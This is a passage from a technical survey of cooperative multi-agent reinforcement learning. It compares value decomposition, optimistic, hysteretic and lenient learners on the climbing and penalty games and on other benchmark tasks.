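Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a richer sum helps. Six agents earned 6 if all played a, nothing if only some did, and 3 if none did. The networks trained on 100,000 random joint actions, of which about 137 would have been the optimum. Of the sums tested, only one with a separate term for every pair of agents ranked the optimum correctly. A sum over every group of three can represent anything that a sum over pairs can, but it gave the optimum a large negative value, so the problem was training rather than the form of the sum. A single network with an output for each of the 729 joint actions did not learn the payoffs in the time allowed.

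### Looser decompositions and their costs

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) keeps the increasing function but weights the squared errors in one of two ways. The first gives the best joint action a weight of 1 and every other joint action a small weight α. The second gives a weight of 1 to every joint action that Q_tot currently undervalues, since one of these could be the true optimum, and α to the rest. The paper proves that, with either weighting, if α is small enough, the best joint action receives the highest fitted value for any table.

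The proof assumes the true joint values are known, but in practice the method has to learn them with a second, unrestricted network. Finding the best joint action in that network would require searching every joint action, so Rashid and colleagues use Q_tot to choose a joint action and the unrestricted network to estimate its value. Q_tot also estimates the values of other joint actions poorly, because the method gives them low weight.

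QTRAN, which Son and colleagues introduced in 2019, also learns an unrestricted joint value Q alongside a sum of individual ones. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, the sum must equal Q at the joint action the agents would choose, and must be at least as high as Q everywhere else. If u is the joint action with the highest sum, then for any other joint action v,

Q(v) ≤ sum(v) ≤ sum(u) = Q(u),

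so u is optimal. In the climbing game, each agent could value a at 5.5 and b and c at 3.5. The sum is then 11 at (a, a), which is correct, and too high everywhere else except (b, b), which does no harm. The agents cannot settle on (b, b), because its sum would have to be both 7 and at least as large as the sum at (a, a), which must be 11 or more.

Enforcing these conditions exactly means checking every joint action, which takes too much computation in a large game. QTRAN therefore only penalises violations, and Rashid and colleagues report that this approach is hard to optimise and performs poorly on complex tasks.

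QPLEX, from 2020, measures how far each agent's action falls short of that agent's favourite, and multiplies these shortfalls by positive weights that can depend on the whole joint action. The favourites have no shortfall, so the joint action that combines them always ranks first, but the weights can give the other joint actions any lower values. If both agents favour a, QPLEX can reproduce the whole climbing table, including the penalties. However, it needs a more complicated network, and agents may not learn the right table even though the network can represent it.

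These methods do not consistently beat QMIX on larger tasks. The usual test is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings. *QSIM* reports results on eight battle maps. QPLEX won more often than QMIX on six, but on one of the others it won only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for QMIX. The second form of weighted QMIX beat QMIX on three of the eight. Rashid and colleagues had reported clearer gains, including on a predator-prey task that QMIX could not solve. In that task, an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do. This is probably less true of most StarCraft maps, since even VDN does well on many of them.

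### The 2020 benchmark

In 2020, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* compared nine algorithms on the climbing and penalty games. The algorithms are now old, but the comparison shows that centralised training did little to help agents avoid these traps. Each episode repeated the game 25 times, so perfect play earned 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game. Each result is the average of five runs.

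| Algorithm | Training | Climbing | Penalty, k = 0 | Penalty, k = −25 to −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Separate | 195 | 250 | 50 |
| IA2C, IPPO | Separate critics | 175 | 250 | 50 |
| MAA2C, MAPPO | Shared critic | 175 | 250 | 50 |
| COMA | Shared critic | 185 | 250 | 50 |
| MADDPG | Joint critics | 170 | 250 | 50 |
| VDN, QMIX | Divided values | 175 | 250 | 50 |

Agents that always play (b, b) score 175, or 50 in the penalty game. All nine algorithms ended at (b, b) once k was −25 or lower. Matignon and colleagues' independent learners usually found an optimum even at k = −100 with a carefully tuned exploration schedule, so this outcome was not inevitable.

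If each run of the climbing game ended at one cell of the table, the reported averages and spreads imply that only five of the 45 runs reached the optimum. Two were among the five runs of independent Q-learning, which has no centralised training, and COMA, VDN and QMIX had one each. Five runs per algorithm are too few to rank them, but the results give no sign that sharing information helped.

A shared critic did help in a simulated warehouse where four robots each see only a small area around them. MAPPO scored 49.4, while IPPO, which is nearly identical but has separate critics, scored 31.8. This doesn't contradict the equality of expected updates, which assumes accurate critics, because a critic with more information can be easier to train. VDN and QMIX scored below 1 on the same task, apparently because rewards were too rare for either method to learn how to divide them among the robots.

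### What separate choices cannot express

Agents can learn the best joint plans and still fail to coordinate when they act separately. Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Negotiated Reasoning*, distinguish this failure from relative overgeneralization during training, in which an agent learns the wrong plan because it misjudges its teammates. In their example, the plans (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally good, and both agents correctly learn to choose each half the time. But because each agent draws separately, they choose different plans in half of all rounds. In Wei and colleagues' method, each agent draws a joint action and plays its own part in it, which can fail in the same way unless both agents' distributions narrow to the same plan.

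Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action-Graph Policies* that separate policies face this limit however good the joint values are. They consider a team in which exactly two of five drones must climb to relay messages. If each drone climbs independently with probability p, the chance that exactly two do so is 10p²(1 − p)³. This chance peaks at only 34.6 per cent, when p = 2/5.

The calculation assumes that all the drones use the same probability. If they can have different policies, two can always climb and the other three always stay, which succeeds every time. When the agents have no private information, some deterministic joint policy is optimal, and separate agents can carry it out. In the climbing game that policy is (a, a), so the limits of separate policies do not explain why agents miss it.

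Private information can limit how well a team coordinates. In the main experiment of Gupta and colleagues, six agents each receive a private number between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if the two with the highest numbers act. If every agent acts when its number exceeds the same threshold, the team succeeds at most 32.9 per cent of the time. The existing methods they tested succeeded between 23 and 45 per cent of the time, and their own method succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time.

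The method builds a network with a node for each action of each agent, passes information between the nodes, and gives every agent a summary before it chooses an action. This lets agents share information about their observations when they act, which VDN and QMIX do not allow. Removing the links between agents lowered the success rate to about that of the older methods. The experiment is good evidence that communication helps, but it doesn't show that agents without communication could do better than they do now.

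### Overestimated joint values

Learning over several steps adds an error that doesn't arise in a one-shot table. VDN and QMIX move their estimate towards the reward plus γ times the highest joint value in the next state, which assumes that the whole team will play optimally from then on. Because the estimates contain errors, taking the maximum tends to select a joint action whose estimated value is too high by chance.

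*QSIM* derives a bound on this bias. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each of N agents has m actions, the expected overestimate is at most σ√(2N ln m). With six actions per agent, the bound is 1.9σ for one agent and 5.0σ for seven. VDN and QMIX build all their joint values from a few individual ones, so their errors are not independent and the bound is only a rough guide for them.

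To reduce the bias, *QSIM* replaces the maximum with a weighted average of the values of the best joint action and those that differ from it in one agent's action. An alternative gets more weight if its effects resemble those of the action it replaces, as measured with a network trained to predict the agents' next observations. Adding this to QMIX raised its win rate on all eight StarCraft maps, from 38 to 76 per cent on one of the hardest and from 15 to 57 per cent on another. The gain was smaller on a newer version of the test that randomises units and starting positions.

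The correction could hurt the team when small deviations from the best plan bring heavy penalties. Suppose the agents will face the climbing table in the next state. The optimum and the four joint actions that differ from it in one agent's action average −9.8, while the five centred on (c, c) average 2.2. An equal-weight average would therefore give the state a lower value once the agents have learned to play the optimum than if they played (c, c). Weighting by similarity reduces this effect if the network distinguishes the penalised actions by their very different results, but the average still includes penalties for mistakes that trained teammates may no longer make.

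## Choosing as if teammates will match one's action

An agent can also do the opposite of *QSIM*'s averaging, and ignore every way in which its teammates might miss their part. It then judges each of its actions by the best joint outcome that includes it. If Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) is the value of agent i playing aᵢ in state s while its teammates play a₋ᵢ, the optimistic value of aᵢ is

Q⁺ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = max Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

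where the maximum runs over all the actions a₋ᵢ that the teammates could take. In the climbing game, this is the largest entry in the action's row or column.

| Action | Agent 1's average | Agent 1's optimistic value | Agent 2's average | Agent 2's optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | -6.33 | 11 | -6.33 | 11 |
| b | -7.67 | 7 | -5.67 | 7 |
| c | 3.67 | 6 | 1.67 | 5 |

Both agents now prefer a, so they play (a, a) and earn 11. A joint-action learner that has tried every combination already has the 11 in its table, so it needs no new information to make this choice. Garrido-Merchán therefore regards optimistic methods as ways to select an equilibrium rather than as improvements in learning.

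### One optimum or several

Jiang and Lu (2023) prove in *Best Possible Q-Learning* that optimistic agents always play the optimum if there is exactly one, in Markov games where every agent sees the state. Q, the optimal joint value, is the expected total reward if the agents play a given joint action now and play optimally afterward.

Let a* be the only best joint action in state s. The optimistic value of agent i's part of a* is Q(s, a*), because the maximum includes the case in which the teammates play their parts. Agent i's other actions have lower optimistic values, because every joint action that includes one of them is worth less than a*. Agent i therefore plays its part of a*, and so does every other agent. If each state has a single best joint action, the team follows the optimal joint policy throughout.

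The proof does not use what the teammates have done so far. An ordinary agent in the climbing game may need to be 77 per cent sure that its partner will play a before it plays a itself, but an optimistic agent plays a regardless. This works if the partner is optimistic too. If the partner always plays b, the optimistic agent keeps playing a and loses 30 in every round.

When a game has two optimal joint actions, optimistic agents can do very badly even if they all follow the same rule. In the penalty game with *k* = −100, both agents give *a* and *c* an optimistic value of 10, and *b* a value of 2. If each breaks the tie at random, they average −45, although the safe equilibrium (*b*, *b*) yields 2. Each agent assumes that its partner will choose the same action, and in half of all rounds both are wrong. Larger teams have more trouble because *n* agents choosing at random among *m* equally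 good plans all pick the same one with probability 1/*m*ⁿ⁻¹, or 1/9 for three agents and three plans.

A near-tie can be as harmful as an exact one when the agents have to estimate the values. If (c, c) paid 9.9 instead of 10, the penalty game would have a single optimum, but an agent whose estimates are off by more than 0.05 might still rank c above a. A tie-breaking convention does not solve this. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, point out that agents that receive separate noisy rewards may never see a tie, and so never use the convention.

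The proof also relies on every agent seeing the state. The two rescuers, for example, might each have a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, and lose 20 if they enter different doors. If each rescuer values the doors as though its partner knew where the victim was and acted optimally, the door its signal points to is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and the other door −6. Both therefore follow their signals, although they would do better to ignore them and always enter the same door. They could earn 6 by pooling their signals, but they cannot do this. If the penalty for splitting up were only 2, following the signals would be the best plan, so the same mistaken valuation would do no harm.

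### Three exploration rules

Claus and Boutilier had already tried optimistic values in 1998, as a way of steering exploration. They replaced the average value in Boltzmann exploration with one of three other quantities:

- The optimistic rule uses the optimistic value of the action.
- The weighted rule multiplies the optimistic value by the probability that the partner will play the matching action, as estimated from its past play.
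- The combined rule uses ρ times the optimistic value plus 1 − ρ times the average value, with ρ between 0 and 1. In the experiment ρ was 0.5.

The last two rules can break a tie between optima because they depend on the partner's behaviour. Suppose k = −10 and the partner has played a in half of all rounds, and b and c in a quarter each.

| Action | Average | Optimistic | Weighted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
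| a | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 6.25 |
| b | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| c | -2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 3.75 |

The optimistic rule leaves a and c level, while the other two favour a, the action the partner already leans towards.

Claus and Boutilier tested the rules on the penalty game with k = −10, over about 60 rounds. The optimistic rule did poorly. Agents that split their choices evenly between a and c would average (10 − 10)/2 = 0, less than the 2 they could get from b. Ordinary Boltzmann exploration sometimes reached an optimum and sometimes settled on (b, b). The weighted and combined rules reached an optimum every time, and the combined rule earned more while learning.

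A penalty of 10 is mild, and the combined rule would have done worse with a larger one. At k = −100, an agent with a random partner would value a at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10 and b at 1.33, so it would start with b. It would prefer a only if ρ were above 0.79. The weighted rule avoids this problem because it counts a mismatch as zero, however large the penalty. But it can go wrong when optimistic values are negative, because multiplying a negative number by a small probability brings it closer to zero and makes an unlikely match look better.

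Optimistic exploration can also help agents leave an inferior equilibrium. One agent can keep playing its part of the optimum until the other notices and follows. Claus and Boutilier observe that this is worthwhile only if the later gains outweigh the earlier losses. In the climbing game, when one agent leaves (b, b) to play a, the team's payoff is 37 lower each round until the partner follows, and only 4 higher each round afterward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the attempt is not worthwhile even if the partner follows after a single round, because the discounted future gains total 36, less than the 37 lost. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is worthwhile if the partner follows within ten rounds.

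Wang and Sandholm turned the idea of combining optimism with evidence about teammates into an algorithm with a guarantee. Each agent replaces the payoff table in each state with a "virtual game", which assigns a payoff of 1 to every optimal joint action and 0 to all others. In the penalty game, this removes both the penalty for a mismatch and the reward for playing (b, b). The agent then randomly samples recent joint actions and plays a best reply to them in the virtual game. Once the sample shows that the team has found an optimal joint action and the others are keeping to it, the agent keeps to it too.

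Because the estimates are noisy, each agent counts a joint action as optimal if its estimated value is within a small margin of the highest. The margin shrinks to zero more slowly than the estimation errors do, so the agents keep true ties and eventually discard false ones. Wang and Sandholm proved that their algorithm reaches an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any shared-reward Markov game, and it was the first to do so. This guarantee concerns the long run. The virtual game does not change the real rewards, so the agents still incur the full penalty for each mismatch while they are settling on an optimum.

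### Friend-Q

The best-known learning rule based on optimistic values is Friend-Q, from Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*. An agent treats the others either as friends, who will help it get the highest reward, or as foes, who will try to prevent this. In the friend version for two agents, agent 1 keeps a Q-value for every joint action and updates it by

Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) + α(r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′₁, a′₂)),

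where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over both agents' next actions. When it has to act, it finds the best joint action in its table and plays its own part.

In a shared-reward game, Friend-Q learns the same table of values as a single controller choosing both actions. The agents therefore learn correct joint values however their teammates behave, as long as they try every joint action often enough. They can still go wrong at the last step, when each agent chooses its action separately. Christianos and colleagues note that Friend-Q with a table is certain to reach the optimum of a one-shot game if there is only one. Friend-Q requires each agent to see what its teammates did, although agents can estimate the same optimistic values from their own actions and rewards alone.

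### Pareto Actor-Critic

Pareto Actor-Critic, from 2022, brings the optimistic assumption to policies trained with neural networks. Christianos and colleagues designed it for no-conflict games. If Gᵢ(π) is agent i's expected return from the joint policy π, the condition is that

argmax Gᵢ(π) = argmax Gⱼ(π) for all agents i and j,

so any joint policy that is best for one agent is best for all of them.

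An ordinary learner looks for a best reply to its teammates' current policies. Pareto Actor-Critic replaces these policies with an assumed one, π⁺₋ᵢ, which is whatever teammate policy would give agent i the highest return:

π⁺₋ᵢ ∈ argmax Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

with the maximum taken over π₋ᵢ. Agent i then chooses πᵢ to maximise Gᵢ(πᵢ, π⁺₋ᵢ). This leads to the joint policy that agent i likes best, and in a no-conflict game all the other agents like it best too. In practice, the algorithm looks up the assumed teammate actions in a joint critic. For each action aᵢ, it finds the a₋ᵢ with the highest Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

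The stag hunt shows how this changes an agent's preferences at the start of training, when its partner still acts at random.

| Agent 1's action | Expected reward, random partner | Expected reward, assumed partner |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | (4 + 0)/2 = 2 | 4 |
| Hare | (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 | 3 |

Hare looks better against a random partner. An ordinary learner therefore plays it more often, which makes Stag less attractive to the partner, and both end up hunting hare. Under the optimistic assumption, Stag's value is 1 higher than Hare's, however rarely the partner actually plays Stag. The assumed partner hunts stag even when agent 1 hunts hare, which would leave the partner with nothing. No sensible partner would do this, but the error is harmless because the assumption only has to rank the right action highest.

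During training, the agents play with their real policies and record what happens. Each agent's critic then reduces the squared difference between its estimate for the joint action actually played, Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), and the target

r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Q̂ is an older copy of the critic, used so that the target doesn't shift at every update. The agent's own next action, a′ᵢ, is drawn from its current policy. The maximum is taken only over the teammates' next actions, whereas Friend-Q also takes it over the agent's own. Because the first reward is the one the team actually received, the critic in the climbing game learns that a mismatch of a and b gives a reward of −30.

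The actor then minimises the average of

−log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) × (Q(s, aᵢ, a⁺₋ᵢ) − V(s)),

where oᵢ is the history of the agent's own observations, a⁺₋ᵢ is the teammates' assumed reply and V(s) is the state's average value under the same assumption. Actions worth more than V(s) become more likely and the others less likely. For an agent that plays Stag and Hare equally often, V(s) is 3.5, so Stag is 0.5 above it and Hare 0.5 below. With an ordinary critic and a random partner, V(s) is 2.25, so Stag is 0.25 below it and Hare 0.25 above.

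Christianos and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that if each agent's policy is stored as a table, small enough updates raise the policy's value against the agent's assumed teammates. This doesn't imply that the real team's reward rises at each step. The agents may be penalized for a long time before their real teammates behave like the assumed ones.

### Why multi-step returns help

As with VDN and QMIX, taking the maximum over estimated values tends to give too high a value. The critic then uses this value as a target for earlier states, so the errors build up. If each maximum is too high by e on average, then in a long task a critic that looks one step ahead ends up overestimating by γe/(1 − γ), which is 9e at γ = 0.9.

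Christianos and colleagues reduce this by adding up the rewards from N real steps before using the critic's estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γᴺ max Q̂,

with the subscript N − 1 on the last reward. The bias falls to γᴺe/(1 − γᴺ), or about 1.4e for five steps at γ = 0.9. The added rewards contain no estimation error, and they come from what the teammates really did.

Using more steps of real rewards also makes the critic less optimistic, because those rewards include the penalties for the team's current mistakes. With a very large N, the critic simply predicts how the present team will do after the current joint action. The actor still assumes the best reply to its current action, so some optimism always remains. Christianos and colleagues admit that mixing the two has no theoretical justification, but found it necessary. In a foraging task where the best possible return was between 0.9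 and 1, the one-step critic's estimates rose well above the agents' real returns, and the agents finished with lower returns. With two, five or ten steps, the estimates stayed close to the real returns and the agents came close to the maximum.

### Where it succeeded

Christianos and colleagues first trained agents on all 21 structurally distinct no-conflict games with two agents and two actions each. Pareto Actor-Critic and Friend-Q reached the best outcome in every game in all five runs. Independent Q-learning and MAA2C, an actor-critic method with a shared critic, did not do so consistently in three games, all of which resemble the stag hunt. Fifteen of the 21 games have only one equilibrium, so agents cannot settle on a worse one.

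The methods differed more clearly on three larger tables: the climbing game with two agents, a version with three, and the penalty game with k = −100. Pareto Actor-Critic was the only method to reach an optimum in all three. Friend-Q solved both climbing games, each of which has a single optimum, but not the penalty game. In each test there, its agents either matched on one of the optima or incurred the penalty of 100.

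It is less clear why Pareto Actor-Critic succeeded in the penalty game, because its assumption ranks a and c equally too. Christianos and colleagues credit the policy network, which learns to settle on one of the equally good equilibria. But if the critic were accurate, the actor's loss would not make an agent prefer the optimum its partner has begun to play. If the two agents had settled on a or c independently, the chance of a match in all five runs would have been one in 32. The critic's errors probably helped. Once one agent mostly plays a, the team rarely plays (c, c), and the critic may lower its estimate for (c, c) after seeing many penalties for similar joint actions. The success is therefore not evidence that optimistic values alone can resolve a tie.

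The result also depended on how the researchers trained the agents. MAA2C and MAPPO reached an optimum in this penalty game, although both had settled on (b, b) in the 2020 benchmark at the same penalty.

The other tasks take many steps and penalize agents for acting alone. In Boulder Push, two agents on an eight-by-eight grid must together push a boulder to the edge. They earn 0.1 for each joint push and lose 0.1 when one of them pushes alone, and each agent earns 1.35 on average under the best joint policy. Pareto Actor-Critic outperformed every other method, but its returns were negative for the first half of training because its agents kept trying to push together despite the penalties. VDN and QMIX also learned to move the boulder, but less reliably.

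In the foraging task, agents earn 1 if enough of them try to collect a piece of food at the same time, and lose 0.6 if too few do. When two agents are needed, an attempt earns a positive reward on average only if the partner joins in more than 37.5 per cent of the time. A partner choosing at random among its five actions joins in at most 20 per cent of the time. Only Pareto Actor-Critic and its approximate version, described below, earned well above zero. With three agents, Pareto Actor-Critic came close to the maximum of 1, while MAPPO earned about 0.6, apparently because its agents could not collect food that needed all three.

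These tasks suit the method well because each gives a large reward for acting together and penalizes acting alone. The competing algorithms are also several years old.

### The cost of the maximum

To find its teammates' best reply, an agent has to check every combination of their actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. Pareto Actor-Critic keeps its network small by taking the teammates' actions as inputs, and it evaluates all the combinations in parallel. But with seven agents and six actions each, it still needs 6⁶, or 46,656, evaluations for every state in the training data.

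An approximate version called PACDCG avoids this by building the joint value from one term per agent and one term per pair:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ).

Each agent is a node in a graph, and each pair of agents is an edge. An algorithm passes messages along the edges to find a joint action with a high total value, without listing every combination of actions. For the same seven agents, the critic must estimate 42 individual and 756 pairwise values per state.

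PACDCG solved the two-agent climbing game and the penalty game. It settled on an inferior equilibrium in the three-agent climbing game, probably because a sum over pairs cannot represent a reward that needs three agents to act together. It earned only slightly more than zero in Boulder Push and about 0.6 in three-agent foraging. Christianos and colleagues also ran it on StarCraft maps with seven and nine agents, too many for the exact method. The approximation is therefore feasible at that size, but because other algorithms also solved these maps, the results do not show that it helps large teams avoid bad equilibria.

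Even with faster computation, agents would still have to discover the optimum. The critic can value a joint action accurately only if the agents have tried it or something like it. Christianos and colleagues estimate that ten agents on a 20-by-20 grid could face 10²⁶ states, with about a million joint actions in each. If only a few of these joint actions succeed and there are no intermediate signals to guide agents toward them, the agents may never find a success to be optimistic about.

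### Assuming that everyone makes the same choice

An agent can also assume that its teammates will do whatever it does. In a symmetric game, all agents have the same actions, and swapping roles only swaps their rewards. The economist John Roemer uses the term "simple Kantian equilibrium" for the action that each agent in such a game would want everyone to take. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, turned this idea into a learning algorithm. It takes the maximum over only the joint actions in which all agents act alike, whereas Friend-Q takes the maximum over all joint actions.

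Assuming that teammates will match one's action makes the greatest difference when the agents' interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that assumes its partner will help it by cooperating values defection at 5 and cooperation at 3. If both agents reason this way, they both defect and each earns 1. An agent that assumes its partner will make the same choice values defection at 1 and cooperation at 3, so two such agents cooperate and each earns 3.

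A Kant-Q agent keeps one Q-value for each action in each state. After each step it learns whether all the agents chose the same action, and it updates its table only if they did. Its teammates' changing behaviour therefore affects how often it updates but not the values it learns. Bharadwaj and colleagues proved that all the agents' tables converge to the same values. As with the optimistic value, the best choice needs to be unique. If two common actions are equally good in some state, small differences between the agents' estimates can keep them choosing different ones indefinitely.

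Agents that explore separately seldom try the same action at the same time. If five agents each pick one of eight actions at random half the time, all five will try a given action that none of them currently favours about once in a million visits to a state. Bharadwaj and colleagues solve this by giving the agents a common random seed, so that they all try the same action at every step of training.

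Kant-Q was tested on a simulated fishery in which every agent decides each month how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double in number up to a limit. The best common policy is for each agent to catch ten tons a month, or 120 tons over a year. With a shared seed, Kant-Q learned exactly this policy for teams of 5 to 200 agents. Without one, five agents caught 50 tons each on average. Independent learners at every team size, and Friend-Q agents in the five-agent version, emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each.

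The Kantian assumption is true of identical programs that receive the same inputs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues propose it for copies of one AI system. It does not protect against an agent that reasons differently, because a Kant-Q agent neither detects nor punishes a partner that always defects.

In shared-reward games, where nobody has a reason to defect, the Kantian assumption that teammates will match one's action can rule out the optimum. The two taxis, for example, do best by serving different groups of passengers. Optimistic taxis value each group at 2, though they still have to break the tie. Kantian taxis value each group at 1 because their assumption rules out splitting up.

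## Optimistic learning without seeing teammates' actions

Friend-Q and Pareto Actor-Critic get an action's optimistic value from learned values of joint actions, which an agent can only learn if it sees what its teammates did. Robots often can't see this, because recognising another machine's action from sensor data is hard. An independent learner sees only its own action and the reward that follows. This is enough in a game without randomness, because the highest reward the agent has received for an action shows what that action is worth when teammates choose the actions that go best with it.

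### Never lowering an estimate

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into a rule called distributed Q-learning. Jiang, Su and Lu (2024), in *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max(Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′ᵢ)).

The agent raises its estimate for an action when a result is higher and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the climbing game, if agent 1 tries *a* twelve times and gets −30 each time, its estimate for *a* stays where it started. The first time agent 2 also plays *a*, the estimate rises to 11 in one step. The estimates for *b* and *c* end at 7 and 6, so agent 1 prefers *a*. The estimates have to start low because the rule can't correct one that starts too high.

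Distributed Q-learning provably finds an optimal joint policy in shared-reward Markov games where rewards and transitions are deterministic. If the agents keep exploring, the team eventually tries every joint action in every state, so each estimate rises to the optimistic value and stops there, because no result exceeds it.

Under a second rule, an agent changes its chosen action only when another action's estimate is strictly higher, so a tie leaves its choice unchanged. Suppose the team in the penalty game finds (a, a) first. Because the reward is shared, both agents receive 10 in the same round, and both switch to a. When they later explore (c, c), the estimate for c also reaches 10, but this only equals the estimate for a, so both agents keep choosing a. Friend-Q agents failed in this game because they had no such rule.

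In tests by Matignon and colleagues, distributed Q-learning found the optimum in all 500 trials of the climbing game, while plain independent learners found it in 16 per cent. Distributed Q-learning also found the optimum in every trial of the penalty game at k = −100. Its agents could keep exploring at a constant rate, because a partner's random move never lowers an estimate.

### Luck that looks like teamwork

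The rule fails when rewards are random. In the version of the climbing game where (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, a single reward of 14 makes the agents permanently prefer b to a. Matignon and colleagues found that distributed Q-learning reached the optimum of this version in only 7 per cent of trials.

A bad outcome can come from a teammate's exploration or from randomness in the environment, and the agent should ignore it only in the first case. Suppose action b earns 14 in half of all rounds and nothing in the rest. The partner may be switching at random between an action that suits b and one that doesn't, in which case b is worth 14 once the partner learns to match it. Or the partner may already be playing the best reply while the reward itself is random, in which case b is worth 7. The agent sees the same rewards either way, so it can't tell from them whether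 to ignore the zeros.

The agent can tell the two cases apart only if its partner's behaviour changes. Once the partner settles on the matching action, the average reward rises to 14 in the first case and stays at 7 in the second.

### Smaller steps for bad news

Hysteretic learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise between averaging and never lowering an estimate. When a result is better than expected, the agent raises its estimate by a fraction α of the difference between the two. When the result is worse, it lowers the estimate by a smaller fraction, hα. With h = 0 this is distributed Q-learning, except for the size of the upward steps, and with h = 1 it is ordinary Q-learning.

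With small steps, an estimate settles where the upward and downward pulls balance. Take agent 1's action a in the climbing game, with a partner that chooses at random and h = 0.1. The possible rewards are 11, −30 and 0. If the estimate is v, the 11 pulls it up by 11 − v, while the other two pull it down by v + 30 and v, at a tenth of the strength:

11 − v = 0.1 × (2v + 30), so v ≈ 6.7.

The same calculation for the other actions and ratios gives agent 1's steady values.

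| Step ratio h | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | -1.6 | -3.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 | -6.3 | -7.7 | 3.7 |

When the ratio h is 0.1, a ranks first even though the partner matches it only a third of the time. At 0.5, the penalties weigh enough that c ranks first, and the agents start on the usual path to (b, b). The top-ranked action changes from a to c at h = 1/7 for agent 1 and 1/5 for agent 2.

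With the random reward, no single ratio h meets both of the agent's requirements. If both agents settle on b, the estimate for b balances at 14/(1 + h), which is 12.7 at h = 0.1 and still too high. It falls below 11 only if h exceeds 3/11, or about 0.27, but a looks best against a random partner only when h is below 1/7, or about 0.14.

Hysteretic learners nevertheless reached the optimum in 82 per cent of trials in this version, probably because they overvalue b only after both agents have adopted it. Against a random partner at h = 0.1, b is worth 5.3 to agent 1 and 6.1 to agent 2, both less than a's 6.7, so the agents usually move towards a at first. Unlike distributed Q-learning, hysteretic learning also needs exploration to fade on a suitable schedule.

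Matignon and colleagues had more success with recursive FMQ (frequency maximum Q-value), which tracks how often an action earns its best reward. If this happens in a fraction F of rounds, the agent values the action at F times its best reward plus (1 − F) times its average reward. For two agents who always play b, the value of b is 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 7 = 10.5, just below the 11 from a. The method is designed for single-state games.

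### Leniency that wears off

An agent can also be optimistic early on, when its teammates are mostly exploring, and less so later. Panait, Sullivan and Luke call this leniency in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (2013), which revises a 2005 report.

Each action has its own temperature T, which starts at 500 and falls by 0.5 per cent every time the agent chooses that action. The agent always learns from a reward that is at least as high as its estimate. It learns from a lower one with probability

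0.01 + 2.5^(−2T).

For roughly the first 900 times it chooses an action, the agent therefore ignores 99 per cent of disappointing rewards. After choosing that action about 1,240 times it counts 17 per cent of them, and after 1,700 times, 84 per cent. Actions it rarely chooses keep a high temperature, so it continues to ignore most disappointing rewards from them. The lowest temperature among the actions also controls exploration, and the agent chooses more greedily as that temperature falls.

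Panait and colleagues follow one run in a harder version of the climbing game, where every cell gives one of two rewards that average to the original. For example, (a, a) gives 10 or 12, and a mismatch of a and b gives 5 or −65. Both agents first value b at about 14, so they play it often and its temperature falls. They then begin to count its zero rewards, which lowers their estimate of b, and they go back to exploring. Because a still has a high temperature, its high rewards count for more than its penalties, and both agents move to a. Its temperature then falls too, until their estimate of it is accurate.

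The table shows the percentage of trials in which each method reached the optimum of the climbing game. The lenient results come from Panait and colleagues. The others come from Matignon and colleagues, who used fewer rounds per trial, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Fixed rewards | Random reward at (b, b) | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 7 | Not tested |
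| Hysteretic learning | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| Lenient learning | 99 | 100 | 94 |

The same idea works in cooperative coevolution, where a program scores each candidate by its best result with several partners. Panait and colleagues used a landscape with a broad peak of 950 and a narrow peak of 1,050. Scoring each candidate with one partner gave an average of 960, while using nine partners, the best fixed number, gave 1,042. Starting with ten partners and soon dropping to two gave 1,047 with the same number of evaluations.

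However, the cooling schedule has to suit the task, and Matignon and colleagues left lenient learning out of their tests because it was too hard to tune. Tuning is harder in tasks with many states because each combination of state and action has to cool separately. In Palmer and colleagues' firefighting game, lenient agents that cooled slowly had still not settled after 10,000 episodes. Agents that cooled quickly were already counting bad results when a period of miscoordination began, and relative overgeneralization returned.

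### Discarding episodes that look like mistakes

Palmer and colleagues propose judging whole episodes. In their game, two agents who both pick the second-best piece of equipment have a 60 per cent chance of earning 1 and otherwise earn 0, for an average of 0.6. Two who both pick the best piece always earn 0.8. If one picks the best and the other the second-best, the reward is −1. An agent that keeps every result from 0 to 1 and discards the −1s would value both choices correctly.

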